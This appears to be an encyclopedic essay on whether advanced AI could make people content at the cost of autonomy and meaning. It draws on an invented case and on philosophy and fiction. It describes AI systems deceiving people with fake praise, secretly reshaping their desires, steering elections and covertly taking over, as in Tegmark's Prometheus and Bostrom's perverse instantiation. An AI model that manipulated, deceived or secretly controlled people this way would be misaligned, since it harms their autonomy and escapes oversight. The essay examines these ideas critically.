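# Whether advanced AI could make people content at the cost of autonomy or meaning

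## What does it mean to be made content, and what might be lost?

Engineered contentment is satisfaction that someone deliberately produces in another person by managing their beliefs, wants or surroundings. Parents, employers, advertisers and governments have all done this on a small scale. Advanced AI could do it far more thoroughly, because one system might have detailed information about a person's life, choose most of what they see and hear, and do nearly any job better than they can. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people living this way would lose anything that matters, and if so, what.

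An invented case helps to separate the questions. Joan is fifty-eight and lives in a prosperous town where AI systems do most of the work. She is healthy, has friends, and walks most mornings to the town archive, where she is cataloguing a century of letters and photographs. She writes a newsletter about what she finds. If asked in a survey how satisfied she was with her life, she would sincerely answer nine out of ten.

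Joan does not know that an AI arranged nearly all of this for her benefit. It got her out of a damp flat and spotted a heart condition before it did any harm. It writes most of the admiring replies to her newsletter, under invented names. Ten years ago, when she was miserable trying to become a composer, the AI began to adjust what she read, whom she met and which of her efforts won praise. Her ambition gradually faded and local history took its place. The AI could catalogue the whole archive in an afternoon, but it leaves the boxes alone so that Joan has something to do.

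### Four ways of making someone content

Improving a person's circumstances means changing the world so that it suits them better, as the AI did with the flat and the heart condition. Doctors and housing officers already do this, and few people would object, except perhaps to the secrecy.

Managing a person's beliefs changes how they see the world without changing the world itself. Joan wanted readers but has only the impression of having them. The invented replies are lies, though an AI could get much the same effect by omission, for instance by hiding from her how few people open the newsletter. This kind of contentment usually lasts only until the person finds out.

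An AI can also make a person content by changing what they want. Joan could not achieve her old ambition, so the AI changed the ambition. This is called preference shaping, and it can be a side effect, as when a system designed only to keep people using it alters what they want. Philosophers use the term adaptive preference for a want that shrinks or shifts to fit what is available, which can happen without outside influence. The resulting contentment need not rest on anything false. Joan, for example, really does love the archive now.

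Giving a person tasks that nobody needs done provides them with occupation and small victories. Some of these tasks, such as crosswords, are openly artificial and deceive nobody. Joan's task is different because she believes the archive would go uncatalogued without her.

Suppose Joan learned the whole truth. Her flat would still be dry, but her pleasure in the replies would vanish at once. She might not mind about the cataloguing, or she might never open another box. Her reaction to the lost music is the hardest to predict, because she would judge the change by wants the AI gave her.

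### Three theories of what is good for a person

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than what is useful for getting something else. It is a wider notion than contentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that everyday talk of happiness often refers to a passing feeling of contentment. It adds that psychologists commonly measure happiness through people's own reports, and that many of them probably assume a life goes well to the extent that the person is contented with it. On that assumption, Joan's nine out of ten is enough to show that her life is going well. Whether the assumption is correct depends on what well-being consists in.

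Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only displeasure bad. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the view its simplest modern form, measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. A hedonist therefore judges Joan's life by adding up how her days feel to her. An invented letter does her as much good as a real one if both delight her equally. The hedonist can still fault the AI, but only for how it affects her feelings. For example, she might find out, or she might have enjoyed a composer's life more. The standard challenge to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank.

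Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. A desire is satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, whatever the person feels. Joan wants people to read her newsletter, but hardly anyone does, so this desire is unsatisfied even though the replies delight her. Her desire to spend her mornings in the archive is satisfied every day. A theorist who counts only present desires will ignore the music, since Joan no longer cares about it. Other theorists look at desires across her whole life, give priority to desires about the shape of that life, or ask what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Each of these approaches may give a different answer.

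Objective-list theory is the view that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. A defender of this view would judge Joan's life by each item on the list. She knows a great deal about the town's past but is badly mistaken about her own. Her friendships may be warm and loyal, though the AI put some of those friends in her way. Critics find the theory élitist because it implies that something can benefit people who neither like it nor want it. Some defenders compromise by saying that the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, reflective judgement is how people decide what goes on the list, and hedonists and desire theorists have no firmer basis for their own theories.

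Judging how well Joan's life is going doesn't settle whether the AI acted wrongly. Someone can think her life is much poorer than it might have been and still believe that nobody may interfere with how people live. Someone else can think she has never been better off but that the AI wronged her by lying.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is governing one's life by motives and values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether people's desires are independent and authentic, from freedom, which concerns whether people can act on those desires. Writers have set quite different requirements for autonomy. Joseph Raz's theory, as summarised by Davradou and Wood (2000) in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of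 options, and independence. For Joan's case, it is useful to distinguish control over one's acts, ownership of one's motives, and having real options.

*Control over one's acts.* No one else controls Joan's actions. She plans her week, weighs her options, changes her mind and keeps her resolutions. But a person can make every decision herself and still have little control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares this to a political leader who holds office but has no real power.

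Control also depends on knowing how one is doing. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that when AI systems that advise people such as doctors and financial professionals give no warning that they are failing, users cannot reliably tell whether their decisions serve their own values, and that this makes them less competent to govern themselves. Joan has a similar problem with her newsletter. She gets the same praise for a dull issue as for a brilliant one, so she cannot use the response to guide her work.

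*Ownership of one's motives.* For the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whether the desire that moves a person to act is their own depends on whether they want to be moved by it. His best-known example, which Pomona College lecture notes quote from a 1971 paper, is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that want. When he takes the drug, he acts, in an important sense, against his own will. A willing addict has the same craving but doesn't object to it.

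Joan easily passes Frankfurt's test, because she wants to catalogue the archive and is glad to want it. But the AI may have produced both the desire and the gladness. Critics of Frankfurt have made this point for decades: if manipulation can create a desire, it can also create approval of that desire, and checking the approval against a higher approval starts a regress. Several philosophers therefore add a condition about history, so that a motive counts as a person's own only if it came about in the right way. The right way has proved difficult to define, since everyone's motives depend partly on things they didn't choose, such as their upbringing.

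*Real options.* Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit. No one pushed or tricked him, and his mind works well, but he can hardly be leading life on his own terms. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, describes a case much closer to Joan's, in which a person with few or no significant options happens to be leading exactly the life they want. Such a person has no say in whether the life continues to suit them. Wall also considers people who deliberate between several courses, pick one, and later learn that it was the only one open. They did what they would have done anyway, but they then judge that their choice lacked something significant.

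So whether Joan had an alternative depends on what the AI would have done if she had gone back to composing. If it would have let her, she had an alternative and did not take it. If it would have lost her applications and made her friends less encouraging until she gave up again, she never had one, although her life up to now might look the same in either case.

### Meaning, flourishing and effort

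Meaning in life is what makes a life significant or worthwhile, as distinct from pleasant or moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) illustrates the distinction with two examples: becoming an excellent dancer, which can add meaning to a life without involving moral virtue, and sacrificing one's own good for others, which some people gain meaning from. Most philosophers also think meaning comes in degrees.

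Philosophers disagree about the source of meaning in life, and *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in Life* sets out the three main positions. Pure subjectivists hold that something adds meaning to a person's life if the person cares about it in a suitable way. Objectivists hold that something can add meaning even if the person does not care about it at all. Hybrid theorists, such as Susan Wolf, hold that meaning requires both that the person cares about something and that it is worth caring about.

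Subjectivists would say that Joan's work on the archive is meaningful because she cares about it. Objectivists and hybrid theorists have to decide whether cataloguing it is worth doing. Inquiry into the past plausibly is, and much more so than keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head, which objectivists cite as a counterexample to subjectivism. It is less clear whether the work is still worthwhile when a machine could finish it within a day.

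Most objective theories of meaning tie it to agency, so a person has to do something, even if only choose or deliberate. A few philosophers argue that being loved, or simply resting, can also add meaning. If the majority are right, an AI cannot give someone a meaningful life in the way it can give them a dry flat, whichever of the four ways it uses to make them content.

Flourishing is a life going well as a whole, including what a person does and becomes as well as how they feel. The idea comes from Aristotle, who thought that the characteristic human activity is reasoning and that the human good lies in doing it well. Some modern objective-list theorists follow him and explain the items on their list as ways of perfecting human nature. They would ask how ten years of arranged success have affected Joan's judgement and her ability to cope with setbacks, which a satisfaction survey doesn't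 measure.

Effortful agency is the pursuit of a goal through one's own exertion and skill, where the outcome depends on how well one does. Joan exerts herself in both the archive and the newsletter. Her work in the archive affects the outcome, since the catalogue will contain errors if she is careless. Her work on the newsletter does not, because she gets applause whatever she writes. Whether anyone needs her to produce the catalogue is a separate question, though people often confuse the two when they say that AI would make human effort pointless.

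### Why the worry survives a safe AI

Most discussion of danger from advanced AI concerns systems that escape human control or people who use them to do harm. Joan's AI involves neither, but people who build these systems have considered that something could still go wrong. At the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses problems that might remain after the more familiar risks have been dealt with. One is that AI systems might end up "puppeting" people, watching their every move and telling them what to do and say, so that they lead good lives of a sort, but without freedom or any pride in accomplishment. He thinks this could come about through ordinary business incentives and transactions to which everyone nominally consents. He is more hopeful about people's sense of purpose, because he thinks they do not need to be the best in the world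 at something to find meaning in it, though society would have to stop tying self-worth to economic value.

Whether an AI that meant well would treat Joan this way depends on what is good for people, which is the point in dispute. The objection that her case only describes a badly designed system has some force, but it assumes an answer to that question. A designer who accepted hedonism could think the system was working as intended, while one who put autonomy first would see a serious failure. Making the AI more obedient or more capable would not settle which designer is right. The same difficulty arises for Amodei, who wants AI models to have their users' long-term interests at heart in a way that thoughtful people would endorse, because thoughtful people have disagreed about those interests since Plato.

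The worry is also distinct from the fear that AI will make people poor. Joan has everything she needs, and a larger income would not give her real readers or restore her old ambition. The worry is different from a fear of extinction, too. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy, as *S-risk mass suffering of humans* reports, distinguishes the risks that everyone dies or suffers terribly from what he calls "i-risk", after the Japanese word *ikigai*, a reason for living. Soenke Ziesche, who uses the same term, explains in Ikigai Tribe's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche* that surviving without suffering is not enough if people have no purpose. That description does not quite fit Joan, who has a sense of purpose and would be puzzled to hear that anything was missing. *AI does not have to kill humans to end the human future* comes closer to her situation with its concern that people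 might survive but lose the capacity to form judgements, take responsibility and shape what happens next.

When many people are poor or suffering, they complain, which gives governments and companies a reason to change course. A town full of people like Joan would produce very few complaints. Its residents would report high satisfaction and would probably vote to keep the system that made them content. People also disagree more deeply about whether such a town is bad than they do about poverty or extinction, which nearly everyone counts as disasters. A convinced hedonist could find no one in the town unhappy and recommend that other towns adopt the same system.

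## What futures have writers described?

Joan's town has many forerunners in fiction and in speculative writing about AI. Her story doesn't explain why the AI looks after her, and writers have imagined different reasons. Some describe rulers or machines that care little for people but find docile ones useful. Others describe an AI that measures happiness or safety so crudely that pursuing it ruins people's lives. In a few stories the AI cares about people and hides its help because it thinks they are better off not knowing.

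### Docile people as a means to something else

The best-known contented society in fiction, in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), has no AI. A small group of World Controllers governs for the sake of stability. The state grows embryos in bottles, stunts the ones it intends for menial work, and plays recorded lessons to sleeping children until they love their assigned place. Adults who feel low take soma, a pleasant drug. The state also keeps people busy on purpose. One Controller, Mustapha Mond, explains that factories could make all the food, but the state keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer. When Ireland tried a four-hour working day, people became restless and took more soma.

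In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the citizens don't know what they are missing, but Mond, one of their rulers, does, because he keeps a safe full of banned books. He cares about the citizens and sincerely thinks their comfort is worth what they have given up for it. He cites an experiment in Ireland, where shorter working hours led to unrest, and another in Cyprus, where a colony made up only of clever people ended in civil war. Huxley invented both results, so they are not evidence about real people. Huxley also assumes that conditioning works on nearly everyone, and Mond sends the exceptions to islands.

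In a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, A. Nobody imagines a similar regime run by a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The AI pursues a single goal of its own. The author expects such an AI to wipe out humanity, and thinks people could realistically survive only as emergency repair staff. In that scenario, the AI keeps a small population in reserve because a severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse might disable its machines but leave human brains working.

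A. Nobody gives three reasons for keeping these caretakers happy. Unhappy people may resist, and the best protection is a life in which people never think of rebelling. People who owe all their comfort to the AI will also want to repair it for their own sakes. The alternative, altering brains or genes to make people obedient, could damage the ingenuity that makes them worth keeping.

The AI would produce this contentment mainly by controlling everything children learned. Within a few generations, people would have no outside standard for judging their lives. They would dread a world without the AI and would keep one another in line. A. Nobody calls the result "Eden 2.0". The first Eden failed because God left the forbidden fruit within reach, so the new one has no fruit. Its residents do light maintenance work, never face famine or war, and cannot have children freely. The author would be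 willing to live there, but doubts that the AI would choose someone with so few practical skills.

A. Nobody, the essay's author, acknowledges several weak points in the argument. A superintelligence would not really need human caretakers, because it could build better backup systems, and it might find even a tiny risk of revolt unacceptable. If it made people too docile, they would be useless in an emergency. A disaster could also cut the caretakers off from the AI's influence, and they might begin to question it just when it needed them. The author expects the most trouble from the limits on having children, given how people have reacted to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. The AI could suppress the urge to have children with drugs or grant permission as a reward, but drugs might dull the caretakers' minds and rewards might cause envy. At the end, the author admits to not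 believing the premise and agrees with any reader who finds the argument a little weak.

The essay also has an inconsistency that the author does not mention. The case for contentment depends partly on genetic engineering being too risky, yet Eden 2.0 allows for people genetically designed for their roles. If the AI could do that safely, it would have less reason to keep anyone happy. The claim about conditioning is also shaky, because it rests on loose comparisons with places such as East Germany and North Korea, where the author concedes that discontent can survive beneath obedience. At most, the essay shows that if an AI wanted alert and cooperative caretakers, making them content would be a sensible way to get them, but it gives little reason to think that an AI would want them.

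In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a "zookeeper" future. An all-powerful AI keeps some people because they are interesting and looking after them takes almost none of its resources, much as people keep pandas in zoos. Because real zoos suit the visitors more than the animals, Tegmark expects people in an AI's zoo to get food, safety and just enough variety to make them worth watching. They know that they are in a zoo, and sometimes lament it.

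An indifferent AI might not even try to keep people content. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes a powerful AI that coexists peacefully with people, but Bess thinks it perhaps more likely that such an AI would ignore them, as people ignore the bacteria in their gut. Any story in which an indifferent AI manages people's happiness has to explain why it would do so.

### A crude measure of happiness

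In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes AIs that achieve the goal their programmers wrote in a way that violates what the programmers intended. He calls this "perverse instantiation". In one example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. In another, an AI whose goal is to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres. A strict hedonist could regard the electrodes as an improvement, since "perverse" here means contrary to what the programmers wanted.

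The AI in these examples may understand exactly what the programmers meant, but its goal is the one they wrote down. Bostrom makes a good argument that knowing what someone else wants doesn't by itself make you want it. The examples assume that somebody gives a very powerful AI a short written goal and cannot correct it afterwards. Developers now shape AI systems largely by training them on examples and feedback, which makes a one-line goal less likely, but feedback can still be a poor guide to what people value.

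Tegmark describes a gentler version, in which the designers of an AI instruct it to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. The AI satisfies this instruction by confining them to a "happiness factory", where it keeps them healthy and entertains them with virtual reality and recreational drugs. It uses the rest of the Earth for other purposes.

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids follow a single directive, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They arrive in the home town of Underhill, who sells inferior robots, and soon do all the work. They apply their directive crudely, forbidding anything that might injure someone, such as driving a car or using a kitchen knife. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play so much better than she ever will.

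The humanoids treat unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy them and ends up in hospital, where an operation leaves him cheerful and convinced that he never invented them. Underhill sees this and quickly tells the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. A survey of his town would find very high satisfaction, partly because people would be afraid to give any other answer.

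Williamson explains why nobody can change the directive. Sledge had seen people use one of his discoveries in a terrible war, so he built the humanoids so that humans could not interfere with them. The story is less convincing when it assumes that machines able to run a planet would count a cut finger as harm but not the loss of nearly everything people enjoy doing.

The AI in "Friendship Is Optimal", a 2012 online story by a writer called Iceman, understands people far better. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a games company builds it to run an online game based on the *My Little Pony* cartoons and gives it the sole goal of satisfying everybody's values through friendship and ponies. The AI discovers how to move a human mind into the game permanently, which destroys the person's body, and persuades nearly everyone on Earth to make the move. Each person becomes a pony in a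 world that the AI designs around them. It doesn't simply give them whatever they ask for. One character, David, has to learn magic from scratch, apparently because he values learning it.

The AI must get people's consent, but the consent need not be informed. According to TV Tropes, it seems to get one man, Lars, drunk to make him easier to persuade. Lars hates his first month as a pony. When he learns that the AI can alter his mind so that he enjoys it, he asks why it didn't lead him to want this sooner, then realises that the miserable month was how it did so. Meanwhile the AI turns the Earth, and later whole galaxies, into computers to run the game, and destroys aliens who do not meet its definition of a human, probably without the people inside ever finding out.

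The pony AI also destroys a rival AI that would have forced every human face into something like a smile, much as in Bostrom's example. Compared with that rival, an AI that satisfies each person's own values looks like a great success. Iceman argues that it still goes wrong because its makers were careless about a few definitions, such as what counts as consent and who counts as human. Such a failure is plausible for any system that follows its instructions to the letter. The story simply assumes that a person survives the transfer into the game and that a sufficiently clever AI could talk almost anyone into it. According to *MLP*, an essay that touches on the story's reception, readers divided about evenly between calling its world a utopia and a horrifying dystopia. This is an informal impression rather than a poll, but it suggests that people can agree on every fact about such a world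 and still disagree about whether it is good.

### Kindness and concealment

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is an early story about machines that mean well and hide what they are doing. Giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small faults, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are causing them on purpose. Some managers distrust the Machines and ignore their advice, so the Machines let those managers' projects go slightly wrong, just enough to make them lose their influence. Calvin thinks the Machines hide this because the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride.

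In Asimov's story, Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never really had one, because wars and economic forces that nobody understood had always decided what happened. This is a serious argument, but someone could accept it and still object to a hidden planner. Asimov doesn't defend Calvin's assumption that the Machines know what is good for humanity, and her account of their motives is a guess. When Byerley asks a Machine about the faults, it declines to explain.

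Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a story in which people hide an AI's influence from the public. A secretive group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds a superintelligent AI called Prometheus and keeps it disconnected from the internet. The team uses Prometheus to make films and design products, which it sells through companies that nobody can trace back to the team. It then launches free news channels and spends about a year earning the public's trust before using them to change people's opinions. Prometheus also designs "persuasion sequences", series of educational videos that each shift viewers' opinions a little and make them want to watch the next.

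The team's companies put many people out of work with their robots, then hire many of them for community projects. Prometheus looks for the jobs most rewarding to the workers and the community for the least money. Unlike Joan's cataloguing, these jobs, such as running schools and caring for the elderly, need doing. Polls show that most voters think their lives are improving. They elect candidates whom Prometheus has secretly selected, and power gradually passes from national governments to an alliance that the team controls.

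Tegmark gives an economic reason for the public's good mood. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4% of the world's income, so anyone who gave them another 4% would double their income. The takeover is harder to believe, because it requires that an AI go from slightly worse than its makers at programming to far better within a day, and that nobody else catch up. Tegmark acknowledges that researchers disagree sharply about whether progress could be that fast or could leave a single party in control. The team's members are idealists, but they work in secret mainly because governments would stop them or steal the AI, not to spare anyone's feelings.

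In one continuation, the team works out how to give Prometheus the goal of a flourishing human society and hands it control. Prometheus might then become what Tegmark calls a "protector god", which tries to make people as happy as possible, but only in ways that leave them feeling in control of their destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It might give a future dictator a fatal stroke, avert a nuclear war through what looks like luck, or plant an idea for a useful invention in someone's mind while they sleep. People still work and invent things, and mostly make their own decisions.

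To stay hidden, the protector god has to let some preventable suffering happen, because a world without any would reveal its existence. Tegmark compares this to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who knew in advance of many German submarine attacks but acted on only some of the warnings, to avoid revealing that they had broken the code. People are also limited to technology that they can understand and reinvent for themselves, and the AI may hold back their progress to keep its secret. Tegmark justifies this arrangement on the grounds that people are happier overall when they feel free. He offers little evidence for this, and feeling free does not show that these people still direct their own lives.

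Prometheus might instead become a "benevolent dictator", which also cares about people but hides nothing important from them. Everyone knows it runs the world, and everyone wears a bracelet through which it can watch, sedate or kill them. Most people approve. Its makers gave it a subtle idea of human flourishing so that it would not simply put everyone on a morphine drip. It divides the Earth into sectors for learning, art, religion, partying and much else, and lets people move between them. In the knowledge sector, it will lead people close to a discovery if they ask, then let them make it themselves. Some people would like more say in how society works, but they keep quiet because opposing the AI would be suicidal. They are worse off in that respect than people in Joshua Krook's guardianship scenario, who willingly let a wiser AI decide.

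Tegmark writes that most people in the dictator's world find their lives fulfilling and meaningful, but he later adds that many come to find them pleasant and meaningless. He thinks this happens because everyone knows there are no real challenges left, since the AI has already made every discovery and will supply anything people ask for. He assumes, without much argument, that knowing this would spoil people's efforts. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which machines far cleverer than humans run an open and mostly cheerful society, suggest that people's efforts need not be spoiled by this knowledge.

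### What the people know

How much people know about their situation has little to do with whether anyone wishes them well.

| Scenario | Aim of those in charge | Effect on people's wants | People's tasks | What people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | Stability | Conditioning from before birth | Real work, some of it needlessly slow | Very little about other ways to live |
| Eden 2.0 | A backup repair crew | Upbringing removes any wish for change | Light maintenance | That the AI rules, but no alternative |
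| Zookeeper | Keeping a curiosity | None intended | Whatever keeps them interesting | That they live in a zoo |
| "With Folded Hands" | Safety and service | Drugs or surgery for the unhappy | Almost none | Almost everything |
| "Friendship Is Optimal" | Satisfied values, with ponies | Changes that the AI steers people to accept | Challenges to suit each person | That an AI runs the game, but not what it does outside |
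| "The Evitable Conflict" | Humanity's good | None directly | Ordinary work | That the Machines advise, but not that they steer |
| Omega story | Power, for idealistic ends | Media shift political opinions | Useful community jobs | Nothing about who is behind the changes |
| Protector god | Happiness and a feeling of control | Small, hidden nudges | Ordinary work and invention | Many doubt that the AI exists |
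| Benevolent dictator | Flourishing | Choice among many ways of life | Hobbies and optional challenges | That the AI rules |

People's contentment also reveals little about the motives of the AI that rules them. Residents of Eden 2.0 and of the benevolent dictator's world are healthy and comfortable, and most of them trust their AI. The dictator is trying to give people good lives for their own sake, whereas the AI in Eden 2.0 would have no further use for its residents once it had built a more reliable repair system. Until then, it could treat them just as well, and they could feel just as grateful.

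## Is feeling content enough for a good life?

On a hedonist view, people in Joan's town, or in the happiness factory in *Life 3.0*, are living well if they enjoy themselves. Most philosophers reject this conclusion, and for decades their main argument was Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment.

### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a tank in which electrodes stimulate a person's brain so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers choose their experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and once inside they don't know they are in the tank. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in for life and expected them to refuse.

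He gave three reasons for refusing. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty, because they no longer have any character traits. Third, the machine confines people to a human-made world, with no access to any deeper reality. This last reason will not persuade readers who doubt that a deeper reality exists.

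Nozick returned to the machine in 1989 and changed the example to answer some obvious worries. Friendly, trustworthy aliens now provide the machine, it can include surprises, and the question is whether to enter it for the rest of one's life. He had no objection to short visits. He also argued, without using a machine, that few parents would wish their child a very satisfying life that depended on deceptions the child never detected. In his example, critics and friends only pretend to admire the child's art, and an apparently faithful partner has secret affairs. Joan's newsletter is a milder case, with a kinder deceiver. Nozick's point is that the deceived child wants the admiration to be real, and enjoys it only because they think it is.

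An argument against hedonism that starts from people's choices needs several steps, because it has to get from what people would choose to what is good for them. The philosophers Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a careful version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even when they set aside their duties to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
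3. The best explanation for this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation for its mattering to so many people is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure is good for a person in itself.
6. It is therefore reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

The dispute is over steps 2 to 4, because Nozick stipulates that the machine feels better and the claim about hedonism is a definition. Surveys can test whether most people prefer reality and can help explain why, but they cannot show that people are right to care about reality, since a majority might care about something that doesn't benefit them.

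Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, defends a simpler reading of Nozick's argument, on which hedonism is false because it implies that plugging into the machine would be best for a person, and it plainly would not be. On this reading, Nozick asks what people would choose only to help them see that life in the machine would not be best. It then matters less if some refuse because they dislike the idea of wires in their skulls, as long as they would still judge the machine life to be worse after setting that dislike aside.

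Bramble thinks the machine is also a problem for desire theory. A few people say they would gladly plug in and have no particular wish for contact with reality. A desire theorist has to agree that the machine would be best for them, but Bramble thinks most of us feel they are making a mistake. Nozick likewise held that a connection to reality is important whether or not anyone wants it.

### The case for hedonism

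Roger Crisp thinks his fellow philosophers gave up on hedonism too quickly. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) counts an experience as a pleasure if the person having it wants it for how it feels. That includes reading *Pride and Prejudice* as well as drinking cold lemonade. A reader who enjoys the novel's wit and characterization may find that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing that enjoyment. Hedonists can therefore value a rich and varied life and need not recommend that everyone take soma, the pleasure drug in *Brave New World*.

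Crisp compares two complete lives to avoid questions about whether anyone would plug into an experience machine. One woman writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave and loving, makes her own major decisions and enjoys all of it. Another spends her whole life in a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences. A hedonist has to say that the two women are equally well off. Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this claim, and tries to explain why they would recoil even if it were true.

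Part of his explanation is that achievement and understanding usually bring enjoyment, so people rarely have to judge them without it. He also relies on the paradox of hedonism, which is that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it than people who care about other things. Caring about real achievement is therefore a good policy even for a hedonist. People who have followed that policy all their lives will go on caring about achievement when they imagine the machine, where doing so no longer brings them more pleasure.

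Crisp also suggests an evolutionary explanation for why people value accomplishment, which is that hunter-gatherer groups probably taught them to by rewarding the most successful members with food and status. He recognises that pleasure has an evolutionary history too. But he thinks its value depends less on other people's attitudes than the value of accomplishment does, because all humans have sought pleasure, while some cultures seem to have cared little about individual achievement.

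Taking a wider view can make an achievement seem less valuable, but it does not diminish enjoyment in the same way. Writing *War and Peace* seems a small thing beside creating a universe, and doing physics as well as Einstein might not seem so valuable if everyone were as clever as he was. Crisp also doubts that autonomy can have the value people give it unless they have free will, which they may not.

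Finally, Crisp imagines a woman with all the achievements and virtues of the first but no enjoyment, and asks whether her life is any good to her. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't fully support his view. Someone can agree that a life without enjoyment is no good to the person living it and still think enjoyment is worth more when what is enjoyed is real. Fred Feldman, whose theory Bramble describes, proposed a form of hedonism in which a pleasure adds more to a life if the person is right about what they are enjoying. On that view, the invented replies would do Joan some good, but less than real ones.

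Bramble also questions Crisp's evolutionary explanation. Even if valuing accomplishment helped people's ancestors survive, it is unclear how that would lead anyone to judge that accomplishment is good for other people. Crisp would also have to say which judgements about well-being people can still trust, because evolution has probably influenced most of them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer explain the reaction differently. Unlike the woman in the machine, the woman who really makes discoveries helps other people. Readers may mistake this benefit to others for a benefit to the woman herself.

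This may well affect how people judge Crisp's pair, but it is a weaker explanation of how they judge a case Shelly Kagan devised. A businessman dies believing that his family loved him and his community respected him, when they were only using him. He may have done as much good for them as he would have for a grateful family and community. Most people still think his life went worse for him than he believed.

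Crisp imagines an angel who offers a soul the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. A hedonist can prefer Haydn's life because of the quality of its pleasures. But suppose the angel also alters the soul's desires so that it will intensely want, and so enjoy, the oyster's experiences. Crisp accepts that the hedonist must then admit the oyster's life could be better, a conclusion many readers will find hard to believe. An AI that could reshape what people enjoy would have the same power as the angel. Richard Taylor's contented Sisyphus, who loves rolling his stone, raises a similar problem.

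The British philosopher David Pearce describes a much more attractive form of engineered happiness. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering in people and other animals. He wants to raise the whole range of moods, so that a bad day would feel better than a good day does now, and a good day would feel better still. He would keep the variation because people who were equally blissful all the time would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

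Pearce argues that differences between moods would guide behavior as pain does now. A person would still pull back from a hot stove or leave a dull job, because the alternative would feel better. They could keep their friends, tastes and ambitions, and might pursue those ambitions with more energy, since low mood often reduces motivation. Some people are already cheerful by temperament and manage their lives well, which gives the idea some support. It is much less certain that a whole population could live well without any feeling worse than mild pleasure.

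Nozick's machine does not count against Pearce's proposal, because these people would live in the real world and could know all about it. A critic could object instead that some of their feelings would not suit their circumstances. Nozick wrote that people want a life and a self that happiness is "a fitting response to", and someone who felt fine at a friend's funeral might seem to be missing something. Pearce could answer that grief is a lot to suffer for the sake of fitting feelings, particularly for people whose lives contain a great deal of it.

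### What people say they would choose

For more than thirty years, philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse the experience machine because they valued reality. Felipe De Brigard challenged that explanation in 2010 by reversing the choice. *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross, 2022) quotes his scenario, in which a man rings your doorbell and explains that your brain has, by mistake, been in an experience machine all along. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

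According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard put this to students with no previous exposure to philosophy, about 24 in each group. When Mr Smith told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When he said they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% chose to stay, and when he said nothing about their real lives, 46% did. In a second neutral version, he warned that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay.

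If reality mattered most to people, far more of these students should have chosen to leave, at least for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. But the groups were very small, and a single student's answer accounts for the difference between the Monaco group and the first neutral group. Still, about half the students in each of those two groups were willing to abandon the only life they had known, which is hard to explain if reality didn't matter to them.

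Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, then let them freely swap one for the other. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did. People who refuse the experience machine may be showing the same bias toward the lives they already have.

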